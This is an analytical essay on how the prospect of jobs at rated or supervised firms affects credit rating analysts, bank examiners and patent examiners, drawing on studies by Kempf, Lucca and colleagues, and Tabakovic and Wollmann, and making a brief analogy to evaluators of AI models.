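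Moody's scale has 21 grades, and each step is called a notch. A committee makes the final decision, but a lead analyst meets the customer, asks for information, proposes a rating and defends it, which gives the analyst room to do the customer a favour. The working-paper version of *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2017) cites research that attributes 30% of the variation in ratings of the same company to individual analysts.

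Kempf also points out that ratings are easier to study than legal cases because a rating is a forecast, which you can check later. Nobody knows how harsh an SEC lawyer ought to have been, so a tough record could mean skill or bias.

### Telling a generous rating from a correct one

A high rating may be a favour, or the company may deserve it. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, distinguished the two by using other agencies' ratings of the same company as a benchmark. If an analyst has always rated a company one notch higher than a rival agency has, the gap may only reflect a difference between the agencies. But if the analyst raises the rating another notch shortly before joining the company, while the rival's rating stays the same, the extra notch looks like a favour.

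The study found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs. According to the SEC, a 2014 version of the paper drew on 167 job moves disclosed by Fitch, Moody's and S&P. The gap between the departing analysts' ratings and the benchmark changed by an average of 0.23 notches over the last five quarters before the move, equivalent to raising about one rating in four by a single notch. This is a small change on a 21-step scale, but a notch can be worth a lot to a company just below an important threshold, such as investment grade.

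Several innocent explanations fit less well. If the company's finances had improved, rival agencies should have noticed too. If the analyst had become more optimistic in general, the analyst's other ratings should have risen, and Cornaggia and colleagues found no evidence that they did. It is harder to rule out that the analyst knew something good about the company that rivals had missed, which would also be a sensible reason to want to work there. But the analyst's ratings should then have become more informative, and market-based measures of the hiring companies' credit quality indicated that they became less so.

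Borrowers also pay the rival agencies, so the benchmark is imperfect. If every agency is too generous, comparing them reveals only how much more generous one analyst was. The sample also includes only analysts who got the job, which leaves out any who inflated a rating in the hope of an offer that never came. The study therefore shows that these analysts did favours, but not that the favours improved anyone's chances of being hired.

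Analysts' accuracy can also be measured by how much their ratings are later corrected. This method suits securitised debt, which is backed by pools of mortgages or other loans and which banks divide into slices called tranches. After an analyst at Moody's rates a new tranche, a separate surveillance team monitors it and changes the rating if necessary. Kempf measured an analyst's inaccuracy as the average number of notches between the original ratings and the surveillance team's ratings three years later, counting errors in both directions. The mean was 2.69 notches and the median was zero, so a minority of very poor ratings produced most of the error. The surveillance team might make mistakes too, but an error that affects all its ratings alike would not make one analyst look better than another.

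### Banks hired the more accurate analysts

Kempf (2020), the published version of *The job rating game*, found that investment banks more often hired the accurate analysts. The data cover 24,406 ratings of securitised debt issued between 2000 and 2009, and 245 analysts at Moody's, 66 of whom left for a leading investment bank. Such banks underwrite the debt, meaning they arrange the deals and sell the securities to investors, so they gain from a generous rating much as a borrower does.

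Kempf compared Moody's analysts who rated the same kind of security in the same half-year. On average, an analyst had about a 7% chance of leaving for a leading bank by the end of the following half-year. For analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate, the chance was 5.5 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 78%. Over an analyst's whole time at Moody's, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 33%.

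The result mostly holds when accuracy is measured by investors' actual losses. Using losses over five years, more accurate analysts were again much more likely to leave for a bank. Using losses over three years, the link was in the same direction but statistically weak, perhaps because many bad loans take longer to fail. Kempf also checked whether the results for junior analysts masked a problem among senior ones. Among senior analysts, recent accuracy was less strongly linked to a move in the next half-year, but accurate analysts were still more likely to leave.

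Kempf found that Moody's was more likely to promote its accurate analysts, which suggests it was not driving them out, though accuracy was less strongly linked to promotion than to getting a job at a bank. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, a study of corporate debt ratings, Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter also found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts, but less likely to promote those who downgraded often. This gives analysts a reason to be lenient even if they have no plans to leave.

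deHaan and colleagues could not tell whether job prospects made SEC lawyers work harder or whether employers simply picked the able ones. Kempf could go further, with repeated ratings by the same people. The working paper looks at what happened when a leading bank began underwriting a kind of security for the first time. Say that a bank moves into student-loan securities but not car-loan securities. Analysts who rate student loans now have better prospects of a bank job, while those who rate car loans do not.

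There were 18 such entries. Beforehand, the affected analysts had performed about as well as the others. Around the announcement and in the following half-year, their ratings needed 0.9 to 1.1 fewer notches of correction than the comparison group's, a large change given that the average correction is 2.69 notches. The calculation controls for each analyst's usual accuracy, so banks picking better analysts can't explain the improvement. The improvement was concentrated among analysts whose background made a move likely, such as those early in their careers. If it had come from the new bank bringing simpler deals, everyone who rated that kind of security should have looked more accurate.

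In a summary of the final article, Kempf (2019) adds a test based on the departures of colleagues who started in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. These departures help predict the analyst's own and should have little to do with how well the analyst rates. That second assumption could fail if, for example, seeing colleagues leave for banks affects an analyst's work in some other way. Still, the two approaches give similar results. When the likelihood of a bank job rises by one standard deviation, ratings become 38% to 44% more accurate.

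This is the best evidence so far for the human-capital hypothesis, because it shows a change in what analysts did while they still worked at the rating agency. The rewards were large enough to motivate them. Kempf quotes a newspaper report of million-dollar pay packages for rating analysts at the height of the mortgage boom.

Kempf concludes that conflicts among individual analysts were unlikely to have been a main cause of the poor ratings before the financial crisis. That is plausible, but comparing leavers with colleagues at the same agency provides only limited evidence for it. If the hope of a bank job had made everyone at Moody's somewhat lenient, the comparison would have missed it. The bank-entry results are evidence against this possibility, since analysts became more accurate when bank jobs became easier to get. But those results concern changes in the number of bank jobs, so they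 don't show what ratings would have been like if there had been none.

### Favours for one bank in particular

Kempf defined optimism as giving a security a better rating than the average of S&P's and Fitch's ratings. Banks in general did not reward optimism, but an analyst who had been optimistic about securities a bank underwrote was more likely to get a job at that bank soon afterwards.

Accuracy still mattered to these banks. Optimism had about a quarter as large an effect (3.0% of a standard deviation, against 12.1% for accuracy), although the working paper describes it as "several magnitudes smaller". Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so it is uncertain which effect is larger. According to ProMarket, an earlier draft found that analysts' accuracy on their future employers' securities began to deteriorate during their last year at Moody's.

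Kempf plays down the problem because few analysts were in a position to do such a favour. Of the 66 who joined a leading bank, 33 had rated its securities at some point, but only 14 had done so in their last year. Kempf takes this as evidence that banks do not mainly hire analysts to reward favours.

But that inference needs a baseline, because the four-to-one ratio alone can't show whether a bank prefers analysts who have rated it. The ranking that Kempf used has 20 banks. Suppose an analyst rates deals from four of them in a year, and all 20 are equally likely to hire. Then about 13 of the 66 would join a bank they had recently rated even if the banks ignored the connection. The actual figure is 14. However, the four is my assumption, and a different number would change the result.

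The ratio does matter for incentives. Most bank jobs came from banks that the analyst had no recent chance to favour, so a reputation for accuracy was more useful than favours. But an analyst can do favours and still build that reputation. Suppose an analyst rates 20 deals, missing by 2 notches on 18 of them and by 4 notches on the two that belong to a bank the analyst hopes to join. The average error is 2.2 notches. A colleague who favours nobody but misses by 2.7 notches every time looks less accurate, so if the bank hires the first analyst, the hire counts as evidence that banks hire for accuracy.

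Moves in the opposite direction, from banks to Moody's, looked harmless. The sample included 53 Moody's analysts who had previously worked at investment banks, 22 of whom rated a former employer. Analysts were about 18% more accurate on their former employers' deals. They also rated those deals slightly more generously than other agencies did, but knowing how the bank worked seems to have improved their accuracy more than any sympathy for it reduced it.

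### Former analysts on the issuer's side

An analyst who was scrupulous at the agency may still weaken its ratings after leaving. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* (Jiang, Wang and Wang, 2018) used LinkedIn profiles to find people who had rated securitised debt at a major agency and then joined a company that issued it. The more of these former analysts an issuer employed, the more likely its new securities were to have inflated ratings, compared with similarly rated securities.

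They measured how far ratings later fell. If two securities both start at Aaa and one drops much further, its original rating was probably too generous. They found the pattern among both top-rated and lower-rated securities. A fall can reflect bad luck, but luck should not consistently favour issuers that employ fewer former analysts.

This looks more like influence that analysts had after leaving the agency than a favour they did while working there. A former analyst may know which weak loans the agency's method overrates. Kempf acknowledges that former analysts may help banks to game the system, and cites an earlier version of this research in support. Causation may also run the other way, because an issuer with poor loans has an unusually good reason to hire someone who understands ratings.

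Expertise could explain both results. Banks use rating skill to structure deals before they sell them, and the skill that made an analyst accurate at Moody's also helps in designing a security that just qualifies for a rating it shouldn't get. So the prospect of a bank job could improve an analyst's work for years and then damage the agency's ratings once the analyst has left. None of these studies estimates the net effect.

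### Does the type of employer explain the disagreement?

The three studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it easy to invent a reason for their different results.

| | Who did the hiring | Yardstick for a correct rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Companies the analyst had rated | Other agencies' ratings and market-based measures | Analysts inflated ratings for the future employer only |
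| Jiang and colleagues | Issuers of securitised debt | Later downgrades | Issuers with more former analysts had more inflated ratings |
| Kempf | Investment banks, mostly ones the analyst had not recently rated | Later corrections, realised losses and other agencies' ratings | Banks favoured accurate analysts; optimism helped only with the bank concerned |

Whether an employer is a rated company or an underwriting bank only partly explains whether it wants flattering ratings or an understanding of risk. Investment banks do seem unusually interested in rating skill, since departures to other employers had at best a weak link with accuracy in Kempf's data. But Kempf also found that underwriters rewarded optimism about their own deals, so the same bank can want a flattering rating from the analyst rating its deal and accuracy from other analysts.

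The timing doesn't fit very well with another explanation, that banks could see mistakes in securitised debt soon enough to know which analysts were good. Kempf's measure uses corrections over the following three years, yet it predicted hiring in the next six months or so, before most of those corrections could have happened. Kempf suggests that banks instead learned about analysts' skill from how well they prepared, what questions they asked, or what other bankers said.

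If the visibility explanation were right, the banks that had just worked with an analyst should have been the best judges of the analyst's accuracy. But accuracy predicted a prompt move to the bank behind the deal much less strongly than a move to another bank (12.6% of a standard deviation against 51.2%). Some of that difference may arise because so few analysts moved to a bank they had just rated, but the result still doesn't support that explanation. A proper test would compare kinds of debt whose errors come to light at different speeds, and none of the three studies does that.

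Kempf attributes the conflicting findings to whether a study looks only at people who had dealt directly with their future employer. Studies that do, such as the one by Cornaggia and colleagues, tend to find favouritism. Studies that follow everyone who moved, such as the one by deHaan and colleagues, tend to find that job prospects encourage good work. Kempf based this explanation on the same studies it is supposed to explain, so as a general rule about occupations it is partly after the fact.

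The Moody's data allow one real test of this explanation, because the agency, the period and the type of security were the same for every analyst. Analysts who were optimistic about a bank's securities were more likely to be hired by that bank but not by other banks, as the explanation predicts, though the evidence is statistically weak. A study of stock analysts by Horton, Serafeim and Wu, which Kempf cites, offers some further support. Analysts forecasting banks' earnings tended to be more optimistic early in the year and more pessimistic towards the end, when a low forecast gives the bank an easy target to beat, and this tendency was stronger when the bank was a potential employer. Because the study looks at potential employers, its result doesn't depend on looking only at the analysts who eventually got a job.

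The explanation also fits the formula for the value of toughness, because only the bank that underwrote the deal loses money from a harsh rating. On this account, AI evaluators who join the developer whose model they tested resemble the analysts studied by Cornaggia and colleagues, while those who join a different developer resemble most of Kempf's analysts.

Kempf favours restricting only moves to entities that an analyst has recently rated, because a broad ban on bank jobs would remove more of the incentive to be accurate.

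### The look-back review

US law lets analysts make these moves but requires the agency to check their old work. Section 932 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, introduced this look-back review. It applies when a former analyst works for a company the agency rates, or for the issuer, underwriter or sponsor of a security it rates, and participated to any degree in rating that company or security during the year before the agency acted on the rating. The agency must then determine whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating, and revise it if appropriate.

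The law does not require the agency to redo the company's rating from scratch. When the SEC wrote the rules to implement the law in 2014, some commenters asked it to require a fresh analysis, and three rating agencies objected to more detailed requirements. Congress had barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so the SEC let the agencies design their own reviews. It suggested they test whether they would have issued a different rating without the conflict.

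An agency that finds such an influence must promptly decide whether to change the current rating, then publish either a revised rating or an affirmation. The announcement must describe the conflict and its impact on the earlier rating. If the agency hasn't published either within fifteen calendar days of discovering the influence, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020) requires it to put the rating on watch and explain why. The SEC originally proposed putting the rating on watch immediately, but dropped the idea after agencies warned that this could disrupt markets.

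A rating can stand even after a review finds that a conflict of interest influenced it. The SEC gives the example of an analyst who raises a company's rating from BBB to AA and then joins the company. The review finds that the upgrade was unjustified and that the prospect of the job influenced it. But the company has since reported good results, and a new analysis supports AA. The agency would affirm the AA rating and disclose that the original upgrade was improper.

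These announcements are required only when a review finds that a conflict influenced a rating. Under a separate requirement, described on the SEC's *NRSRO Employment Transition Report* page, a registered rating agency must report when someone who worked there in the previous five years joins a company connected with a rating the agency issued in the twelve months before the move. The requirement covers senior officers, people who helped rate the new employer, and their supervisors. The SEC publishes the reports and had received 244 by the end of 2013.

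The clearest benefit so far has come from the disclosure. The law made agencies report where their former analysts went to work, and Cornaggia and colleagues, as outside researchers, used those reports to find a pattern of inflated ratings.

There is much less evidence that the reviews improved ratings. When SEC staff examined the agencies in 2013, all of them had written policies for look-back reviews. But an agency can start a review only if it notices where a former analyst has gone. The staff judged that eight agencies, two larger and six smaller, either did not consistently conduct adequate searches for this information or lacked adequate policies for the searches.

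Kempf found that analysts who left for banks were no longer more accurate than their colleagues between 2010 and 2012. The new rules, or the bad publicity around such moves, may have weakened the incentive to impress banks. But banks issued so little securitised debt in those years that the comparison has only 80 observations, and the result could easily be noise.

Broader studies of the period cannot isolate the effect of the look-back reviews either, because the reviews were only one of many changes in the Dodd-Frank Act. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* concluded that raising the agencies' legal and regulatory costs might have made ratings worse, as agencies became more protective of their reputations. Look-back reviews also address only the analyst's conflict of interest, not the agency's own. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found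 that agencies' conflicts still mattered most with their most profitable clients, and that settlements with the US government had not prevented inflated ratings.

The design has two weaknesses that better compliance would not fix. First, the agency investigates itself, and if it finds a problem, it has to announce that it published a compromised rating. Second, it has to find the problem in a single file. An average shift of 0.23 notches is detectable across 167 job moves, but two honest analysts can easily differ by a whole notch on one company, so a reviewer who sees a rating one notch higher than expected usually cannot tell a favour from a reasonable difference of opinion.

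## Bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise

Researchers could detect favours by rating analysts partly because the agencies publish their ratings. Bank examiners also grade companies, but their grades are secret, and examiners of the largest American banks often have desks inside the bank. Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access and has compared them to these resident examiners.

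### A desk at the bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), one of twelve regional banks in the US central bank, the Federal Reserve System, supervises some of the country's biggest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it stationed two kinds of examiner inside them, according to a 2014 ProPublica investigation. Business-line specialists studied how the bank made money, while risk specialists each continuously examined one subject, such as credit or legal compliance. Both groups answered to the senior New York Fed official at the bank.

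Examiners grade each bank from 1, the best, to 5. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), the grade legally belongs to the regulator, and the bank needs permission to share it with most outsiders. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) explains that when a bank graded 1 or 2 has a problem, regulators typically use informal agreements that they don't publish.

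The secrecy is justified because a bad grade could start a run on the bank. But it also changes what an examiner gains from being tough. Other banks never see the examiner's work, so toughness is a weaker signal to them, as it is when findings are redacted in the formula for the value of toughness. Examiners can still learn things on the job that employers will pay for.

The law requires banks to give the New York Fed any information it asks for, but examiners have to know what to ask for, and banks can be slow to respond. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed risk specialist stationed at Goldman Sachs, needed two requests and several months to get the firm's conflict-of-interest policies.

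### When regulators leave

Lucca and colleagues could not see how strict each examiner was, so they looked at when people changed jobs. They used a professional networking site to collect 34,064 CVs of people who had worked for a US banking regulator, and traced those people's job moves from 1988 to 2013. To measure strictness, they counted the most severe public orders that each federal agency issued in each state and year. These included cease-and-desist orders, which can limit a bank's growth or make it sell assets, and suspensions of deposit insurance.

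If banks hire regulators as a reward for leniency, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is intense. Lucca and colleagues call this the quid-pro-quo view, a form of the rent-seeking hypothesis. Under their alternative, "regulatory schooling", people join an agency to learn new rules and leave when that knowledge is valuable, so strict periods should bring more moves in both directions. This view combines the human-capital hypothesis with Zheng's market-expansion idea that regulators have an incentive to complicate the rules.

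By the study's estimates, about seven extra orders in a state in a given year were associated with a rise of 1.7 percentage points in a person's chance of moving into regulation that year, which averaged roughly 4%. The chance of moving out, which averaged roughly 3%, rose by 0.3 points.

Trouble at local banks could explain the increase in hiring, because agencies issue more orders and hire more staff when banks are failing. The regressions on enforcement control for national conditions but not for the health of each state's banks. Local trouble would not explain the increase in departures, because Lucca and colleagues found in the same data that regulators are less likely to leave when local banks are in trouble. The increase in departures is therefore better evidence against quid pro quo, although it is small.

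Even so, the study doesn't identify which regulators were strict. If an agency doubled its orders and a bank hired the one examiner who had argued against all of them, the data would show a departure during a strict period, which would count as evidence against quid pro quo. The data also cover all moves to the private sector, not just moves to banks that the person supervised. About 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who have never examined a bank. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve". They also cite research with Sumit Agarwal that used the confidential grades and found more moves to the private sector among state regulators who graded banks harshly.

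Lucca and colleagues' clearest finding is about staff retention. About 88% of people who started at a regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. Lucca and colleagues warn that tighter limits on the jobs regulators can take later, without other changes to what they are offered, could make it harder to recruit and keep good people.

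### What happens at the firms that hire them

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites a sample of 994 listed financial firms, 31% of which had at least one former regulator as a director or senior executive. The sample comes from *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017), which studied what happened after former regulators joined these firms.

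In the quarter after a hire, the firm's risk fell on both market and balance-sheet measures, and the firm did more to manage risk. The change was largest when the recruit came from a prudential regulator, which monitors how much risk financial firms take. Shive and Forster did not find this change at unregulated firms.

If firms hired former regulators to get away with taking more risk, you would expect their risk to rise after the hire rather than fall. The recruits may well have made their new employers safer. But firms choose when to hire, and a bank that has already decided to be more careful, perhaps because its examiners insisted, might hire a former regulator as part of that effort. Its risk would then have fallen even without the hire.

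*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced hiring a former regulator, according to the journal's summary. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million. Investors may have either valued the person's expertise or expected gentler treatment from regulators. A drop in fines after a hire is also hard to interpret, because it could be a favour or the bank could have become safer and broken fewer rules.

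None of this shows how the recruits behaved while they were still regulators. The study also follows top executives and directors, a small, senior minority of the people who leave.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim reported that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and that managers watered down findings to reach consensus. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts, even if some of them proved disruptive.

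Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011. She was worried by what she saw at Goldman, so she bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

Some of the recordings concern a deal from January 2012. Goldman agreed to hold shares in the Brazilian subsidiary of Santander, a Spanish bank, for a few years in return for a fee of about $40 million. The deal helped Santander announce early that it had met a new capital requirement. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady", but said the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers it did not have.

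The contract appeared to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was there for Goldman's own benefit, and the examiners did not press the point. Afterwards one of them worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. The worry had some basis, since Goldman had told them about this deal itself, but it gives the bank some control over how hard its examiners push.

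Segarra's main task was to judge whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman had no such policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Silva pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct and asked why she couldn't say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and needed to improve it dramatically. She refused to change her finding, though she said her superiors could overrule it. About a week later, on 23 May 2012, Silva fired her.

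The New York Fed said it dismissed Segarra only for her performance. Her manager had told her that colleagues found her too sharp, and ProPublica heard her interrupt people on the recordings. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, but two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code did not amount to the policy the guidance called for. Silva seems to have agreed with Segarra that Goldman's arrangements were inadequate but disagreed with her about how bluntly to say so.

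Segarra sued, but the courts never decided who was right. In *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), the Second Circuit appeals court held that the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her three superiors, and agreed that she had failed to state a valid claim against the New York Fed. ProPublica's *Fed Tapes* reported that after the recordings came out, the Federal Reserve Board, which oversees the regional Reserve Banks, began a review of whether senior officials were hearing examiners' views.

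The recordings are decent evidence of deference but weak evidence about the revolving door. ProPublica's account doesn't suggest that Silva wanted a job at Goldman. He was also new to bank supervision, so long familiarity with the firm probably doesn't explain his caution. Much of the pressure came from inside the New York Fed. Goldman pointed out that Segarra had unsuccessfully interviewed there three times (she remembered four). That might suggest a grudge, but it also means that the toughest examiner in the story is the one known to have sought work at Goldman.

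### Confidential documents at Goldman

Rohit Bansal spent seven years at the New York Fed and was lead examiner for a bank that the 2021 order calls Bank A. Goldman hired him in July 2014. His new boss, Joseph Jiampietro, was advising Bank A on a possible merger.

Bansal had signed a form that barred him from accepting pay from Bank A, a Goldman client, for a year. Goldman's outside lawyers took this to rule out only direct dealings with Bank A, and he joined an internal call about the bank on his first day. New York's state financial regulator disagreed, saying the New York Fed's ethics office had told Bansal in writing that he could not work on Bank A for Goldman until February 2015, and that he had passed this on to Goldman, according to *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in ‘revolving-door’ case*.

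In August Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of an unpublished Federal Reserve framework for assessing how banks manage risk. He called it "highly confidential" and asked Jiampietro not to distribute it. Three days later, material from it appeared in a presentation to another bank.

On 23 September, after dinner with former colleagues, Bansal told Jiampietro by phone that regulators would not raise Bank A's grade for management. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer and talked for an hour. He denied passing on the grade, but the administrative judge who wrote the order did not believe him.

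Three days later, Bansal circulated another confidential document during a conference call, and Goldman's lawyers began to investigate. Goldman fired both men within a week and reported the matter to the authorities, as the Federal Reserve Board's *Fed Leak Case Against Goldman* records. Goldman later paid $50 million to the state regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

Bansal got documents from a former colleague at the New York Fed, who received a year's probation. Bansal received two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service, and the Federal Reserve Board banned him from banking. The sentencing judge called his motives selfish but the documents "innocuous", according to Wealth Professional's *Two years’ probation after man’s reputation was “trashed on the internet”*.

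Jiampietro's lawyer said his client had never asked for or used confidential supervisory information, Ingram reported in *Fed penalizes Goldman Sachs for use of confidential data*. In 2021 the administrative judge found misconduct over the framework and the grade, but a hearing was still needed to determine whether Jiampietro had been dishonest or had wilfully disregarded Goldman's safety. Whether he had read the other documents also remained in dispute. The case ended in April 2022, when he agreed to a permanent ban from banking (Federal Reserve Board, 2022).

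Bansal's offence was misusing contacts and documents after he left. The order contains no allegation that he went easy on Bank A, and several of its executives disliked him. Goldman wanted his knowledge of how regulators think and could legitimately pay for it, but some of what he knew was confidential.

The case also suggests that an employer can learn little about an examiner whose work is secret. The judge noted credible evidence that Bansal had a history of misconduct and dishonesty at the New York Fed, which Goldman apparently did not know about when it hired him.

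### The one-year ban

Bansal's form applied a restriction that Congress created in 2004, now in section 1820(k) of title 12 of the US Code. The rules implementing it, published in the Federal Register as *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), cover people who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. For a year after leaving, they may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from that bank, its holding company or certain related firms. For a violation, the regulator must seek either an industry ban of up to five years or a fine of up to $250,000, according to the OCC (2005), another federal bank regulator.

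The ban originally applied to few people. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended it from about 100 of its examiners to about 250 (Federal Reserve Board, 2016). It also barred former officers of its regional banks for a year from representing anyone before its staff.

The ban is close to the narrow restriction Kempf favours for rating analysts, since an examiner can still move to a bank they never supervised. However, it depends on who pays the former examiner, so they can advise a bank they supervised while another firm pays their salary, as Bansal's case shows.

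The ban also only delays the reward. Suppose a bank job would pay an examiner $200,000 a year more than their current one, and the examiner plans to retire in ten years. Waiting a year reduces the total gain from $2 million to $1.8 million. A bank willing to wait could still make the offer worthwhile, although the examiner would have to trust it for longer.

PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators joining institutions they had regulated. The ban would remove the reward for favouring a particular bank. It would also make the job less attractive, which is a serious problem if agencies already struggle to keep their best-educated staff.

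Compliance with the one-year ban is better documented than its effects. The Federal Reserve's inspector general visited four regional banks to check whether they were following the rule. *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2020) called for a clearer definition of who was covered. But even perfect compliance would not show that examiners had become tougher. The 2016 expansion put roughly 150 more examiners under the ban at once, so the Federal Reserve could test for an effect by comparing the grades they gave banks before and after with those given by examiners whose status did not change. Outsiders can't do this because the grades are secret.

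### Moving examiners between banks

Rotation is meant to prevent a different problem, cultural capture. The New York Fed typically tries to move examiners every few years, according to ProPublica. One manager's impression was that capture set in within three weeks, and if that is right, rotating examiners every few years is much too slow.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations resident inspectors at power plants, and has traditionally limited them to about seven years at one site. For both regulators, rotation reduces the risk that inspectors become too friendly with the staff, but each replacement has to learn the site from scratch before they are as good at noticing when something is wrong. The nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if an inspector has become too friendly. In banking, that depends almost entirely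 on the examiner's colleagues and supervisors.

Rotation can also weaken the one-year ban. An examiner who spends four years at one bank and then a full year at another can quit and join the first bank immediately, because the ban covers only banks the examiner supervised in the last twelve months. A longer look-back period would fix this.

Some of the better evidence on how much the choice of examiner matters comes from banks that federal and state regulators take turns examining on a fixed schedule. The Hoover Institution's *Evidence on the Revolving Door, Regulatory Capture, and Policy Inconsistencies* reports that Amit Seru, one of Lucca's co-authors, used that schedule to show that American bank regulation is inconsistent. Because the bank doesn't choose whose turn it is, a regular difference between the two agencies' grades probably reflects the examiners and not the bank. The difference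 doesn't show which agency is right, but it can reveal leniency that would go unnoticed if the same agency examined the bank every time.

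## Patent examiners and drug reviewers hired by applicants

Of the older occupations, patent examining comes closest to one person passing or failing one product. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decides whether an application for a single invention succeeds, while bank examiners grade whole institutions.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied just over a million patent decisions and found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and also to firms that might have hired them but didn't. This is better evidence for the rent-seeking hypothesis than anything found at the SEC, the rating agencies or the banks.

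### How an application reaches an examiner

Most inventors hire a law firm to write the application and deal with the USPTO. Even Lockheed Martin and General Electric outsource most of their filings. The USPTO sorts applications by technology and sends each one to an "art unit", a group of examiners with a narrow speciality. One unit handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives. Within the unit, applications go to examiners almost at random. This matters because examiners who could choose their applications might look generous to a favourite firm just by picking its best ones.

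A patent application's claims define what the patent would stop others from making or using. The examiner usually rejects some or all of them at first, and the law firm narrows the wording and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. Nearly any application could succeed if the applicant narrowed it enough, so when one fails, it is usually because the examiner insisted on claims so narrow that the applicant gave up.

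A supervisor has to review every decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors are busy with their own cases and are rewarded for their unit's output, which rejections slow down. Even junior examiners therefore have a lot of discretion.

Many patent examiners leave within a few years for the law firms that file the applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000. The gain may be much smaller for an examiner without a law degree, who would become a patent agent earning $100,000 or more.

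The examiner and the law firm know each other's names because both appear on the cover page of every letter, which doesn't name the inventing company. For example, the USPTO addressed a letter rejecting Google's 1998 application for PageRank, its web-search algorithm, to Harrity & Snyder, a law firm in Virginia. Law firms can also ask to discuss an application with the examiner by phone or in person, and the USPTO does not require a record of these conversations.

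### More patents for future employers

Tabakovic and Wollmann used the USPTO's public lists of licensed patent practitioners to identify which examiners joined which firms. Nearly all the hiring firms were law firms, so the study is not about examiners who joined the inventing companies. The main sample has 1,023,669 applications from 2001 to 2015, of which 63% succeeded. Examiners who later became practitioners handled 7% of the applications.

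A patent application was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to be granted if the firm that filed it later hired the examiner. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for how generous each examiner was and how successful each firm was overall. At that figure, an examiner who would otherwise have granted 67 out of 100 applications granted roughly 75 or 76 when they came from a future employer.

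Patents that examiners granted to their future employers were also broader. Examination normally adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, which usually narrows it, but examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for these firms. The claims data contain errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not correct, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on grants.

They measured each patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. They report that patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations, though converting the coefficients exactly gives 19% to 24%. This is evidence against the explanation that the examiners had simply spotted good inventions their colleagues would have missed, because the extra patents should then have attracted at least as many citations as the others.

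The size of the drop is harder to explain. If leniency raises grants from 67 to 75.5, the extra patents are only 11% of the total. Even if nobody ever cited them, average citations would fall by 11%, about half the estimated drop. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be 11%. Some of the difference may also come from examiners working in fields where patents get few citations. When Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's patents only with that examiner's other patents, the drop was about a third smaller. I therefore trust the direction of this result much more than its size.

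### Firms that might have hired the examiner

An examiner might favour a future employer without wanting anything from it. Suppose an examiner gets on well with an attorney, gives that attorney's applications the benefit of the doubt, and later joins the attorney's firm because a friend works there. The data would show extra grants to a future employer, even though the prospect of a job there had not influenced the examiner's decisions.

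Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms located near the one that hired the examiner. Surveys suggest that, for a given type of work, people care most about location when choosing an employer. An examiner who joins a firm in Chicago probably wanted to live there but would not have known in advance which local firms would have a vacancy, so it would have made sense to stay on good terms with several. A friendship at the hiring firm, by contrast, would give the examiner no reason to be lenient with nearby firms.

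The test leaves out every application from the examiner's actual employer. The grant figures below adjust for how generous each examiner is overall and how successful each firm or city is overall.

| Law firm that filed the application | Extra chance of a grant | Citations to the patents |
|---|---|---|
| Later hired the examiner | 8.5 points | 21–27% fewer |
| In the same ZIP code as the firm that did | 5.0 points | 6–8% fewer |
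| Elsewhere in the same city | 2.3 points | 6–11% fewer |

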